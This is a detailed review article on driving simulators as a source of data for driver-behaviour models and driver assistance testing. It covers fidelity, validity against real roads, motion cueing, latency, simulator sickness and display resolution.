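# Driving simulators as a source of data for driver assistance and driver models, and how well the results hold on real roads

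## What driving simulators are and why they are used to collect data

A driving simulator is a seat or cab with real controls, in which a person drives a virtual vehicle through a virtual scene. Many times a second, a program calculates how the vehicle would respond to the steering wheel and pedals, then updates the picture, the sound and, in some simulators, the movement of the seat. Because the program computes the vehicle, the road and the other traffic, it can record all of them alongside the driver's actions. Driving schools use simulators for teaching, and clinics use them to judge whether patients are fit to drive. Researchers and car makers use the recordings to build models of drivers and to test advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), which warn, brake or steer while a human remains the driver.

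### From a desk to a dome

Simulators differ most visibly in physical fidelity, meaning how closely their motion, images, sound and controls match those of a real car. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of work on where drivers look, lists a single monitor with a joystick among its examples of low-fidelity simulators. The usual next step up is a gaming wheel and pedals. Zhang, Ergan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones*, used a Logitech wheel and the simulation program CARLA to record 33 licensed drivers passing road works. Other teams replace the monitor with a virtual-reality headset. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) used one while recording brain signals, gaze and steering, and lost 12 of its 32 participants to motion sickness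 or weak engagement with the task.

Simulators with a fixed cab, which does not move, are in the middle of the range. Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015) used one in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*. It had a real car seat, steering wheel and manual gearbox, and three screens that covered a 180-degree view. The wheel and pedals gave no active resistance.

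The most advanced simulators put a whole cab on a moving platform, sometimes inside a dome. In *Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles*, Romano, Godio and colleagues (2026) put professional truck drivers in the cabin of a Volvo lorry on Sim IV, a moving-base simulator at the Swedish road research institute VTI. The largest machine at the University of Iowa's National Advanced Driving Simulator moves in 13 degrees of freedom (independent directions of travel or rotation) and surrounds the driver with a 360-degree picture from 16 projectors, according to *TRAVERSE* (2024). These machines are expensive and cannot be moved to another site. Even they reproduce only part of a real car's acceleration, because the platform soon runs out of room. A newer hybrid avoids that problem by putting the driver of a real, moving car in a mixed-reality headset. *Fly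 Away* (2025), a paper on air taxis, cites a comparison of six set-ups in which participants rated this hybrid highest for realistic motion.

A simulator's place in this range is not a direct guide to how far its data can be trusted. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, fidelity does not track validity directly, and much depends on which measure one compares. De Winter, van Leeuwen and Happee (2012) add in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Driving Simulators* that extra realism makes a simulator more complex and can weaken the experimenter's control.

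The word "simulation" also covers tests with no human driver. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) describes this kind as running mathematical models of sensors, surroundings, vehicle dynamics and road users to generate synthetic sensor data. Some software, such as CARLA, is used both for these tests and for driving-simulator experiments with people. In *PersonaDrive* (2026), 15 people drove in CARLA with a wheel and pedals, following instructions to adopt different driving styles. The researchers used recordings of their driving to give a driving program a human style, then evaluated the program on 220 other routes, where it drove by itself.

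### What people build from the recordings

A driver-behaviour model is a formula or trained program that predicts what a driver does, or infers the driver's state from measurements. Control models predict actions, such as how hard someone accelerates behind another car, when they brake and how they steer. A typical car-following model computes the follower's acceleration, after a delay for reaction time, from the difference in speed between the two cars and the time headway, which is the seconds the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. Zhang and colleagues trained a more elaborate model that uses two seconds of the car's motion, the driver's steering, pedal use and gaze, and the layout of the road works to predict the car's path over the next five seconds.

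State detectors infer a condition such as sleepiness or distraction from camera images, steering or body signals. The simulator's log is as useful here as its pictures because it records when something happened to the driver. For *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026), researchers filmed 30 people with three cameras while they played a word game in the driver's seat and the vehicle's systems behaved unexpectedly. The log showed when each unexpected behaviour occurred, so the researchers knew which seconds of video to examine for a reaction.

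Engineers can judge whether an automated system handled a sudden hazard acceptably by comparing it with a reference driver, a description of what a human would have done. The data for a reference driver need not come from a simulator. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* reports that Feng Guo's group drew about 300,000 segments of human driving from a database of real journeys to set such a benchmark.

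### Simulators against other sources of driving data

Driving data can also come from three other sources. On a test track, people drive real cars on a closed road. Roadside video tracks every vehicle through a stretch of public road. In a naturalistic driving study, volunteers drive as usual for months in cars fitted with cameras and sensors, without instructions or staged events. The largest of these studies in the United States is SHRP 2. TRB's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* puts it at more than 3,500 drivers aged 16 to 98, in six states over three years.

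| | Driving simulator | Test track | Roadside video | Naturalistic study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Traffic, weather and road all set in advance | Layout and staged traffic, but not weather | None | None |
| Repeatability | Same event for every driver | Close | No two events alike | No two events alike |
| Danger | Sickness, but no collisions | Low, with soft targets | None added | Ordinary risk of driving |
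| Cost | From a desk set to a purpose-built hall | Moderate to high per event | Low per vehicle | Very high |
| Knowledge of the driver | Detailed | Detailed | Almost none | Detailed |
| Realism | Lowest | Real car, artificial setting | Real traffic | Real traffic, real errands |

Simulators measure precisely, a strength that outsiders tend to overlook. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment with an instrumented car in which the researchers could not determine the distance from the car to a stop line, which the simulator supplied at once. Roadside video has other weaknesses. In *From driving simulator experiments to field traffic application*, Paschalidis, Choudhury and Hess (2021) list short observation times, measurement errors, causes that are hard to separate and, above all, a lack of information about the driver. A camera over a motorway can show that one car follows another closely,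 but not the driver's age or whether the driver is tired.

Sources disagree about whether people in naturalistic driving studies drive as they normally would. Paschalidis and colleagues suspect that these volunteers, like people in simulators, may not. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) reports that drivers soon disregarded the equipment. The recordings support the second view, since they include severe fatigue, aggressive driving and traffic violations, which few people would choose to let an observer see.

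Driving in a simulator is less realistic than driving on a road partly because drivers know that a crash will hurt nobody. This safety makes it ethical to test exhausted or medically impaired people, but it also removes a reason for caution. *The validity of a low cost simulator* adds that the social and motivational pressures of everyday driving, such as being late for work, are missing too. De Winter and colleagues repeat a thought experiment by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, who imagined a simulator consisting of an actual car and a reset button that instantly undoes all damage to people and equipment after a crash. Evans asked which experiments on this perfect simulator would add to basic knowledge about driving, and took the answer as an upper limit on what better simulators could achieve. If drivers take more risks because they can undo a crash, better graphics will not solve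 that problem.

The National Advanced Driving Simulator in Iowa acknowledges drawbacks of simulators in *Simulator vs. On-Road Evaluation*, including sickness, poor reproduction of parking and reversing, and the risk that some drivers treat a desktop simulator as a game.

### How rare a crash is

Researchers accept these faults mainly because the events that matter most for safety almost never happen while anyone is recording. In the 100-car study, drivers covered more than 42,000 hours and had 82 crashes, or about one every 510 hours. Serious crashes were rarer still. The 82 include clipped kerbs and parking blocks, and police reports exist for only 15 of them.

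National statistics allow a check. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, gives 3,294 billion vehicle miles for that year and about 6.18 million police-reported crashes. Dividing one by the other would mislead, since a crash often involves more than one vehicle and the question is how long a single driver drives before being in one. NSC, the US National Safety Council, reproduces the count of drivers involved: about 10.9 million, of whom 55,620 were in fatal crashes. That makes one police-reported involvement per 301,000 miles. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, it comes to about 10,000 hours. (At 40 miles per hour the figure would fall by a quarter.)

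| Event for one driver | Data | Hours of driving per event |
|---|---|---|
| Near-crash | 100-car study | 55 |
| Any crash, kerb strikes included | 100-car study | 510 |
| Any crash | SHRP 2 | 650 |
| Police-reported crash | 100-car study | 2,800 |
| Police-reported crash | United States, 2024 | 10,000 |
| Fatal crash | United States, 2024 | 2 million |

The SHRP 2 line is based on the 1,541 crashes and roughly one million hours of video in *The SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study*. Its rate for crashes of any kind is fairly close to that of the 100-car study, but its near-crash rate is almost seven times lower. SHRP 2 recorded 2,705 near-crashes, or one per 370 hours. A crash requires physical contact, while the number of near-crashes depends on how severe a manoeuvre must be to count and how analysts search the recordings, which probably explains much of the gap. The two estimates for police-reported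 crashes also differ widely, and the one from the 100-car study is based on 15 events among volunteers in the Washington area.

If 40 people each spend an hour in a simulator, including practice, and each meets one staged emergency, such as a car ahead that brakes to a halt without warning, the experiment produces 40 emergencies in 40 hours. At the crash rate in the 100-car study, 40 hours of ordinary driving would produce an expected 0.08 crashes. Collecting 40 crashes at that rate would take about 20,000 hours, and collecting 40 police-reported crashes at the national rate would take about 400,000 hours.

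The comparison assumes that a staged emergency is as useful as a real one. It also assumes only one per driver, because a driver who has just met a stalled car round a bend will watch for another. Less startling situations can be repeated. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each driver met road works 36 times in six drives of about five minutes each. The data include 1,183 of the 1,188 possible encounters, from less than 17 hours of driving.

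A more serious objection to the arithmetic is that it counts hazards but leaves out the state drivers are in when they meet them. In the 100-car study, nearly 80 percent of crashes involved inattention in the three seconds before the conflict began. A simulator can make the car ahead brake on cue, but the experimenter must also create the inattention, usually by giving the driver a task, whereas on the road drivers choose when to look away. A simulator also cannot show how often a hazard occurs, because the experimenter decides that in advance. Estimating how many crashes a new warning would prevent therefore requires real driving data for the frequency of the hazard and, usually, simulator data for the response to it.

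### Absolute and relative validity

Validity is the extent to which drivers respond in the simulator as they would on the road. Researchers distinguish between absolute and relative validity. A measure has absolute validity if it takes about the same value in the simulator as on the road. It has relative validity if its values differ between the two but change in the same direction and order across conditions.

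A simulator result can have relative validity without absolute validity. In an invented example, drivers on a real road average 80 km/h normally and 74 km/h while talking on the phone, and the same drivers average 90 and 83 km/h in a simulator. The simulator speeds are about 10 km/h too high, so they lack absolute validity. But talking on the phone slows the drivers by a similar amount in both places, 6 km/h on the road and 7 km/h in the simulator, so the measure has relative validity.

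Authors differ in how strictly they define relative validity. Knapper and colleagues require the changes in the simulator and on the road to be similar in size as well as direction, whereas others require only the same direction. Matowicki and Přibyl (2017), in *Cross-Study Research on Utility and Validity of Driving Simulator*, count as relatively valid an experiment in which a redesigned village entrance cut speeds by 25.7 percent in the simulator and 8.6 percent on the road. A planner could conclude from the simulator that the redesign works, but would expect about three times the speed reduction measured on the road.

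The kind of validity a study needs depends on how its results will be used. If drivers in a simulator brake 1.0 second after collision warning design A and 1.2 seconds after design B, and the true values on the road are 1.3 and 1.5 seconds, the simulator still ranks the designs correctly. Ranking needs only relative validity, but it needs it for both designs. If design B warns with a short jerk of the brakes, a simulator with a fixed cab cannot reproduce the jerk, and the ranking may reverse on the road.

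Setting a parameter requires absolute validity. Suppose an engineer uses the 1.0 second from the simulator as the driver's reaction time in a warning system, so that the alarm sounds at the last moment when a driver with that reaction time can still stop. Real drivers need 0.3 seconds more. At 100 km/h a car covers about 8 metres in that time, so the warning comes 8 metres too late.

Romano and colleagues make the same point about fitting driver models in general, and add that no simulator, whatever its quality, fully meets the demand. Their own results show what is at stake. They describe the speed *v* at which a truck driver takes a curve of radius *R* as

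v = v₀ (R / 250)^δ

where v₀ is the speed in a curve of 250 metres and the exponent δ expresses how strongly the driver slows for tighter curves. A driver who always tolerated the same sideways acceleration would have an exponent of 0.5. Eight drivers on Sim IV gave 0.23, with v₀ at 60 km/h. Logs from Volvo trucks in ordinary service gave 0.46 and 54.5 km/h. In both places drivers slow down for tighter curves, so the direction agrees. Put a curve of 125 metres into the two formulas, though, and the simulator version predicts 51 km/h where the road version predicts 40. Some of that gap may not be the simulator's fault, since the logged trucks drove on other roads, with traffic and with other speed limits. Still, a fuel or safety calculation built on the simulator's exponent would send trucks through sharp bends much too fast.

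Matowicki and Přibyl conclude that road measurements remain necessary wherever absolute validity matters, and that a simulator validated in one setting needs to be checked again in another. Knapper and colleagues point out that validating every simulator for every task on a real road would cancel most of the savings in cost and danger that justify using a simulator. In practice, researchers validate a few measures and argue by analogy that the others are valid too.

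### Domain shift

Validity concerns measurements, but trained models have a related problem called domain shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Paschalidis and colleagues call much the same problem "transferability", and ask whether a model estimated in one context still holds in another.

Simulator data can differ from real driving in several ways. Drivers may behave differently, as the truck drivers did. The inputs may look different, as when a program learns from computer-drawn road scenes and then receives camera images of real ones. The drivers may also be unrepresentative, and those Zhang and colleagues recorded were 18 to 34 years old. The other traffic may be artificial too. In the same experiment, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled how the surrounding vehicles followed one another, so the recordings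 show how people drive among cars controlled by that formula.

Driving also differs between real roads, so such differences are not unique to simulators. Paschalidis and colleagues found that car-following models based on data from a simulator in Leeds matched traffic on a British motorway better than traffic on a Californian one, though they fitted neither well enough for direct use.

Domain shift is easy to miss because the usual test of a trained program does not expose it. If researchers train a program on data from 30 drivers in a simulator and test it on three other drivers in the same simulator, they learn whether it works for new drivers. The road, the traffic and the images stay the same, so a program can score very well and still fail in a real car.

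## Reproducing the car's movement

Simulator data differ from road data partly because a simulator cannot fully reproduce the car's movement. A car needs a long stretch of road to speed up and stop, but even very large simulators have only a few tens of metres to move in. Following a single press of the brake pedal shows where the simulator's response is delayed and where the force on the driver is weaker than in a real car.

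### From the pedal to the platform

In a real car, the brake pedal pushes back harder as the driver presses it, and drivers use that force to judge how strongly they are braking. A spring under a desk pedal is a rough substitute. *The upgrade of an advanced driving simulator* (Solernou, Horrobin and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer copy at the University of Leeds, which connects the original brake pedal of a Nissan Qashqai to a motor that can push back with up to 1,000 newtons. A small computer reads the pedal and sends the reading to the vehicle model.

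A vehicle model is a set of equations that calculates how the car moves. It turns the pedal reading into a braking torque on each wheel, and the torque makes the wheel turn a little too slowly for the speed of the car. The mismatch is called slip:

s = (v − ωr) / v

where v is the car's speed, ω the wheel's rate of rotation and r its radius. A tyre model then calculates the force between tyre and road from the slip, the load on the wheel and the grip of the surface. In gentle braking the force grows almost in proportion to the slip. Beyond a certain slip it reaches a peak and then falls as the wheel begins to lock. A simple formula is therefore good enough for ordinary stops, but a study of emergency braking depends on how well the model handles the peak.

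The car's deceleration is the sum of the tyre forces divided by its mass. A 1,500-kilogram car needs about 5,900 newtons of braking force to slow at 0.4 g (four tenths of the acceleration of gravity), which is a firm but non-emergency stop.

If the vehicle model is wrong, the error is hard to spot in the data. Blana (1996), in *Driving simulator validation studies*, gives the example of a simulated braking system that is only half working and produces consistent but incorrect braking forces. Careful teams therefore check the model against a real car. Talsma, Hassanain and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research*, tuned their model, including its regenerative braking force, to match a Hyundai Kona that they had driven on a closed track. The calculated movement closely matched the real car's, but the platform's movement was much weaker,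 so the main loss in that simulator came after the vehicle model.

Delay builds up along the same path. Hägglund (2023), in *Implementation of a latency controller in an 8-DOF driving simulator*, separates the waiting time until the program next reads its inputs, a fixed time for calculation and communication, and the time the machinery takes to respond. The waiting time is trivial. On Sim IV, the Swedish simulator that the truck drivers used, the program runs 200 times a second, so an input waits 2.5 milliseconds on average. The machinery matters far more, as measurements on Renault's Ultimate simulator show. Lucas, Colombet and colleagues (2019), in *Study of latency gap corrections in a dynamic driving simulator*, give these figures for slow movements, at one cycle every five seconds:

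| Part of the simulator | Calculation and communication | Response of the machinery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged platform under the cab | 30–35 ms | 35 ms | 65–70 ms |
| Rails that carry the platform | 15–20 ms | 200 ms | 215–220 ms |
| Picture | – | – | 75 ms |

The driver therefore sees the car slow down about 145 milliseconds before the rails deliver their share of the force. Lucas and colleagues tried delaying the picture by the same 145 milliseconds. The 24 participants, who sat in a self-driving car on a simulated motorway, commented favourably, but the paper has no sickness scores. The delay also has a drawback for anyone who is actually driving, because at 110 km/h a picture 220 milliseconds old shows the car almost 7 metres behind its current position.

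Such delays change how people steer. In a double lane change experiment cited by Hägglund, drivers with a larger delay turned the wheel further and overshot their heading. A long delay can also overlap with the car's own response time, so the driver is in effect handling a different car (Melzi and Previati, 2024, *Analysing the impact of mechanical latency on the perception of lateral dynamics*). Engineers can shorten the delay by predicting the platform's response and sending the command early. Hägglund did this for forward and backward movement on Sim IV and reduced the delay, but did not test whether drivers noticed.

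### Motion cueing

Motion cueing is the set of rules that turns the simulated car's accelerations into movements that a platform of limited travel can make. It works because people cannot feel constant speed, and the balance organs in the inner ear cannot distinguish a steady acceleration from a tilt. Leaning the cab forwards therefore gives the driver the same forward pull as braking.

The oldest method, classical washout, begins by scaling the motion down. Talsma and colleagues multiplied forward accelerations by 0.7 and sideways ones by 0.5, partly because people often find full-strength motion in a simulator too intense. A high-pass filter, which lets quick changes through and removes slow ones, then leaves only the start of each acceleration for the platform to reproduce. After a sudden step in acceleration, the output of the simplest such filter shrinks as

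a(t) = a₀ e^(−2πft)

where f is the filter's cut-off frequency. With a cut-off of 0.5 Hz, about 4 percent of the step remains after one second. By then the platform has moved away from the middle of its range, and the algorithm brings it back slowly enough that the driver should not notice. This return is the "washout" of the name.

Tilting supplies the sustained part of the acceleration. If the cab leans at an angle θ, gravity pulls the driver forwards with

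a = g sin θ

and as long as the screen tilts with the cab, the driver has no visual sign of leaning. The lean must also be slow, because people notice a quick rotation. Kolff, Himmels and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of motion mismatches on ratings of motion incongruence and simulator sickness*, held it below 3 degrees per second, a limit they take from work published by Reymond and Kemeny in 2000.

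At that limit of 3 degrees per second, the cab cannot lean fast enough to reproduce an ordinary stop. Braking at 0.4 g from 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 25 metres. To simulate 0.4 g, the cab must lean about 24 degrees, which takes about 8 seconds. When the car stops, the cab has leaned less than 11 degrees and the driver feels only 0.18 g. The cab then needs another 3.5 seconds to level out, during which the driver still feels braking although the car is stationary. Many platforms could not lean 24 degrees in any case, and Sim IV's platform reaches only about 16.

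Until the cab has finished leaning, the platform has to accelerate backwards to make up the difference. The table shows what happens in the same stop if the platform starts from rest and the cab begins to lean at once.

| Share of the deceleration reproduced | Lean needed | Time to reach it | Distance the platform moves* | Platform speed at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24° | 7.9 s | 21 m | 10.7 m/s |
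| 80% | 19° | 6.2 s | 16 m | 7.9 m/s |
| 50% | 12° | 3.8 s | 8.5 m | 3.7 m/s |
| 30% | 7° | 2.3 s | 2.1 m | 1.3 m/s |

*Until the lean is complete or the car has stopped, whichever comes first.

Two of the best-known large simulators can travel a little under 20 metres. *Motion Characteristics of the National Advanced Driving Simulator* (Schwarz, Gates and Papelis, 2003) gives 64 by 64 feet (19.5 by 19.5 metres) for the one in Iowa, and BMW's Sapphire Space has rails of 19.1 by 15.7 metres. Reproducing the whole stop would take 21 metres, and at the end the platform would still be moving backwards at almost 40 km/h. Hägglund mentions simulators with 35 metres of travel in one direction, but the platform would have only 14 metres left in which to stop. It would have to brake about as hard as the simulated car had, and the driver would feel a push although the car had already stopped.

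Smaller machines must scale the motion down much further. The platform at Leeds moves on 5-metre rails at up to 2 m/s, which rules out every row of the table except the last. Even in that case, a platform that starts from the middle has only 0.4 metres left to stop after travelling 2.1 metres, and the jolt from stopping would be stronger than the braking being simulated. Moving the platform to one end beforehand helps, but only if the program can predict that the driver is about to brake rather than accelerate.

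### Looking ahead

Predictive control uses such knowledge systematically. Many times a second, a program takes in new information, simulates possible platform movements over the next few seconds and picks the one with the lowest total of errors and penalties that stays within the limits of travel, speed and acceleration. *A nonlinear real time capable motion cueing algorithm* (2025) places this approach between the older filters and newer methods that use neural networks.

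Kotian, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators*, looked 3 seconds ahead in 60 steps. Put simply, their program minimised

J = W (f − f_ref)² + w c² + penalties

where f is the force the platform would produce, f_ref the scaled force from the vehicle model, and c the predicted conflict between what the passenger senses and what the passenger expects. Raising w makes the ride more comfortable and less accurate.

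The method's weakness is that nobody knows what a human driver will do in the next 3 seconds. Kotian and colleagues avoided the problem by replaying a recorded drive to passengers. So did Kolff and colleagues, whose program was given the whole drive in advance and could start the platform rolling gently forwards before a stop, so that braking first had to cancel that speed. Even with this advantage, they could reproduce at most 80 percent of the car's motion on BMW's 19-metre rails, in a town drive that never exceeded 50 km/h, and the share would be lower with a person driving freely.

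### What weaker motion does to driving

On the road, drivers usually brake to a stop at a fairly even rate. In simulators they tend to brake later and harder, and often press the pedal several times. *Affording Realistic Stopping Behavior* attributes this to distorted perception of distance, speed, acceleration and time to collision (the gap to the vehicle or line ahead divided by the closing speed). The paper reproduces the braking patterns of various simulators by changing only two numbers in a driver model: how strongly the driver corrects errors, and the perceived time to collision at which braking begins. Jamson and Smith (2003), in *Are You Used to It Yet?*, blame the shortage of visual and physical cues in fixed-cab simulators, and add that drivers have to adapt their behaviour.

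Experiments that vary only the motion suggest that it explains part of the difference between braking in a simulator and in a real car. El Hamdani, Bouchner and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Physical Motion Cues on Driver Braking Performance*, had people stop at a line with no motion, mild motion and full motion, and found that full motion made the braking smoother. *Fidelity Assessment of Motion Platform Cueing* (2023) also compared the simulator with a real car on a track. As the motion grew stronger, the braking of the 24 drivers generally came closer to braking in the real car, with some exceptions. A braking model fitted to simulator data therefore partly reflects the motion platform, and a different platform setting would have produced different parameters.

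Steering is less straightforward. *Modelling visual-vestibular integration and behavioural adaptation in the driving simulator* (2018) brings together experiments in which people drove a slalom with scaled-down motion. At first they followed the course less accurately and put more effort into steering, but their performance partly recovered with practice. The paper's explanation is that drivers behave as if the car were turning more slowly than it is. However, drivers followed the path better with moderately reduced motion than with full-strength motion, so good performance in a simulator does not prove that its motion is accurate.

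In bends, sideways force acts as a warning to slow down, and scaling the force down weakens the warning. The force grows with the square of the speed, so in a simulator that reproduced 40 percent of it, a driver who relied on it alone would have to go 1.6 times as fast to feel the usual push. The real effect should be much smaller, because drivers also watch the road and the speedometer. The effect is consistent with the behavior of truck drivers on Sim IV, who slowed down too little for tight curves, although that study did not vary the motion.

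### Simulator sickness

The most widely accepted explanation of simulator sickness is sensory conflict, a mismatch between the movement people sense and the movement they expect from experience. In a fixed cab, the screen shows the car braking but the driver feels no deceleration. On a moving platform, the force may be too weak, too late or in the wrong direction. People without working organs of balance do not get motion sick, which fits the theory. According to Talsma and colleagues, older people are less prone to sickness in cars but more prone to it in simulators. This also fits the theory, since long driving experience may give them firmer expectations, which the simulator violates.

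Researchers measure simulator sickness by asking participants how they feel. The Simulator Sickness Questionnaire has 16 items, too many to answer while driving, so participants fill it in before and after the drive. The Misery Scale (MISC) is a single rating from 0 (no problems) to 10 (vomiting), with symptoms such as dizziness and headache at 2 to 5 and nausea from 6 upwards. Participants can call out a score every 30 seconds. Kolff and colleagues instead had them turn a knob whenever their sickness changed, which made it possible to link sickness to particular bends and stops. However, asking people repeatedly how they feel may influence their answers. Sickness can also affect the driving data, because people who feel ill may drive differently.

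Adding motion to a simulator can make sickness worse. Kotian and colleagues drove 20 people around a virtual town for half an hour on each of four days, with different motion each day. A motionless platform caused the least sickness, but participants rated it the least realistic. Among the three moving versions, the one designed to reproduce forces accurately while minimising sensory conflict lowered the average sickness score from about 3 to between 1.5 and 2. One participant dropped out with this version, compared with four with a standard washout algorithm and six with the version that aimed only at accurate force. Participants rated the three about equally realistic, which suggests that weak motion of the right shape is nearly as convincing as stronger motion. However, the advantage over standard washout only just reached statistical significance, and the participants were young and unusually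 prone to motion sickness.

Kolff and colleagues had 52 BMW employees sit through the same two-minute town drive twelve times in a BMW simulator that moves on rails, while the researchers weakened, removed or reversed the motion in one direction or in all of them. Reversed motion made people sickest, followed by missing motion and then weakened motion, whereas in Delft no motion at all was best. Errors in braking and accelerating did more harm than errors in cornering, and errors in the car's rotation did the least.

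The size of the platform may explain the difference. Much of a small platform's movement consists of leaning, returning to the centre and stopping short, which the real car does not do. A platform on large rails has room to move mostly as the car would, so leaving out the movement is a greater error than reproducing it imperfectly. Earlier studies cited by Kolff and colleagues fit this explanation, since small platforms brought no benefit or made sickness worse, while platforms on rails reduced it. But de Winkel, Talsma and Happee's meta-analysis of 41 studies found that motion had only a minor effect, which was not statistically significant.

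Talsma and colleagues tested whether sickness in a simulator resembles sickness in a car. They drove 25 people along a 2.5-kilometre route on a former airfield in the Hyundai, alternating calm driving with slaloms and stop-and-go driving at one cycle every five seconds, the rhythm that makes people sickest. On another day, the same people experienced a copy of the drive in a simulator. Both times they were passengers solving Sudoku puzzles.

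Sickness rose and fell at the same points in the car and the simulator, and people who felt worse in the car tended to feel worse in the simulator (a correlation of 0.57). But sickness was much milder in the simulator, where the average MISC score was 1.33, compared with 3.43 in the car. Fourteen people stopped the car drive early, and nobody stopped the simulator drive. Talsma and colleagues conclude that the simulator has relative validity for sickness, and that a conversion factor might make its results applicable to real cars.

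The mild symptoms are unsurprising given the platform's settings. It used no tilt, and its high-pass filters had cut-offs of 1.4 and 1.9 Hz, far above the slalom's 0.2 Hz. Together with the scaling, the filters should let through only about 7 percent of the car's acceleration at that frequency. The platform could not have reproduced the full movement anyway, because swaying once every five seconds with a peak acceleration of 1 m/s² takes 0.63 metres to each side, and it had only 0.5.

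A single conversion factor also looks doubtful. The averages for the whole drive differ by a factor of 2.6, but *Modelling individual motion sickness accumulation in vehicles and driving simulators* (Kotian, Pool and Happee, 2023), which uses the same recordings, gives scores at the end of the drive of about 5.5 and 1.5, a factor of 3.7. The passengers were looking at puzzles, so the experiment shows little about drivers who watch a screen, for whom the picture is a large part of the sensory conflict. In *Moving base driving simulators potential carsickness research*, sixteen blindfolded people who swayed from side to side for 15 minutes reached average scores of about 2 from motion alone.

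### A real car with virtual traffic

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the driver wears a headset in a real car, so no motion cueing is needed. The car drives on an empty track while the headset adds virtual vehicles to the driver's view or replaces the view. Sensors track the car's position and the direction of the driver's head to keep the virtual traffic in the right place. When the driver brakes for a virtual lorry, the real tyres produce the full force for as long as the braking lasts. The virtual vehicle ahead can stop suddenly without any risk of a collision.

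Delay remains, but it now affects the picture instead of the platform's movement. In an experiment by Blissing and colleagues, people drove real cars through a slalom while headsets showed them the road by video, with extra delay added. *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (2018) reports that these drivers could compensate by changing how they drove. That is reassuring for safety, but it makes the data less reliable because the instruments record the changed driving. The runs were also too short to show whether the delay would have made people sick.

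The method needs a lot of space. A stop from 100 km/h at 0.4 g takes about 100 metres, reaching that speed takes perhaps 150 more, and following another car at 100 km/h for one minute takes 1.7 kilometres. The virtual road must also fit the real ground, so a flat airfield cannot reproduce a mountain pass. *High Speed Emulation in a Vehicle-in-the-Loop Driving Simulator* (2022) describes a way to use less space. A test car with computer-controlled steering on all four wheels drives slowly, but it rotates like a car at motorway speed and its steering wheel feels the same as in one, while the headset shows the faster journey. This allows longer high-speed journeys on the same track, but the real car becomes partly a motion platform again.

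Vehicle-in-the-loop testing also gives up some of the safety and experimental control that simulators offer. When a driver swerves to avoid a virtual pedestrian, the real car swerves too, so experiments with very sleepy or drunk people need a second set of controls or have to stay in the laboratory. Rain and cold also change the tyres' grip from one participant to the next.

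## Images, traffic and measuring instruments

Drivers in a simulator judge speed and distance mainly by eye, because a motion platform reproduces only part of the car's movement and a fixed cab reproduces none. They react to the traffic shown on the screen, and how much of their reaction is recorded depends on the measuring instruments.

### Judging the car ahead

The main visual sign that another car is getting closer is that it looks bigger. The angle it spans at the driver's eye is

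θ = 2 arctan(w / 2d)

where w is its width and d its distance. A car 1.8 metres wide spans 0.69 degrees at 150 metres, or about 21 pixels on a display with 30 pixels per degree. Once the gap has shrunk by 10 metres, the car spans 0.74 degrees and has grown by only 1.5 pixels. The eye can resolve about one sixtieth of a degree, so a display needs about 60 pixels per degree to match it.

Many simulators fall well short of that. Jamson's *Image Characteristics and Their Effect on Driving Simulator Validity* compared two versions of the Leeds simulator's picture, with 17 and 23 pixels per degree. The three monitors in *Supporting Car-Following Behavior through V2V-Based Beyond-Visual-Range Information Display* (2025) are sharper, with 5,760 pixels across 150 degrees, an average of 38 per degree.

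| Display | Pixels per degree | Width of the car at 150 m | Growth after closing 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, coarser picture | 17 | 11 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| Leeds, finer picture | 23 | 16 pixels | 1.1 pixels |
| Three monitors, 2025 | 38 | 26 pixels | 1.9 pixels |
| Limit of the eye | 60 | 41 pixels | 2.9 pixels |

Software can shade the pixels along an object's edge, so that half a pixel of growth shows as a faint change in brightness. The effect of the remaining loss depends on how fast the gap is closing. The car's visual angle grows at about wv/d², where w is the car's width, v the closing speed and d the distance. Researchers often put the slowest growth that people notice at about 0.003 radians (0.17 degrees) per second, although some dispute that there is a sharp threshold. A driver 150 metres behind another car and gaining on it at 20 km/h is far below that rate, and would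 probably miss the cue on a real road too. A driver approaching a stationary queue at 100 km/h reaches that rate at about 130 metres, where the image of the last car widens by 5 pixels per second on the display with 30 pixels per degree. A coarse display therefore does most harm to slow judgements at long range, in which drivers compare a car's apparent size with its size a few seconds earlier.

Overtaking on a country road depends on such judgements. If passing takes 9 seconds and the oncoming car closes at 200 km/h, the driver has to judge a car 500 metres away, which is 6 pixels wide on the same display. Jamson cites an experiment by Staplin in which drivers' choice of gaps in traffic came closer to their real choices as the picture became sharper. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025) used a virtual-reality simulator to compare driving with and without an assistant that warns against unsafe overtaking.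 That comparison does not need as good a display as measuring the gaps that drivers would accept on a real road.

A simulator's image can be sharp and still show other cars at the wrong size. Stam (2013), in *Headway Performance in the University of Twente Driving Simulator*, photographed the same model of car from the driver's seat of a real car and from that of the simulator. At about 22 metres the real car spanned 4.04 degrees and the simulated one 3.07. Stam gives the average difference as 32 percent, which is how much larger the real car looked, so the simulated car was about a quarter too small. At 22 metres it looked like a real car about 8 metres farther away. The supplier had never calibrated the installation. Even so, when Stam told 22 people to take up a given distance or time behind the car ahead, their headways in the simulator did not differ significantly from those they kept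 on a public motorway. Perhaps they relied on other cues, such as the car's position relative to the horizon. A test with 22 people could also miss a moderate difference.

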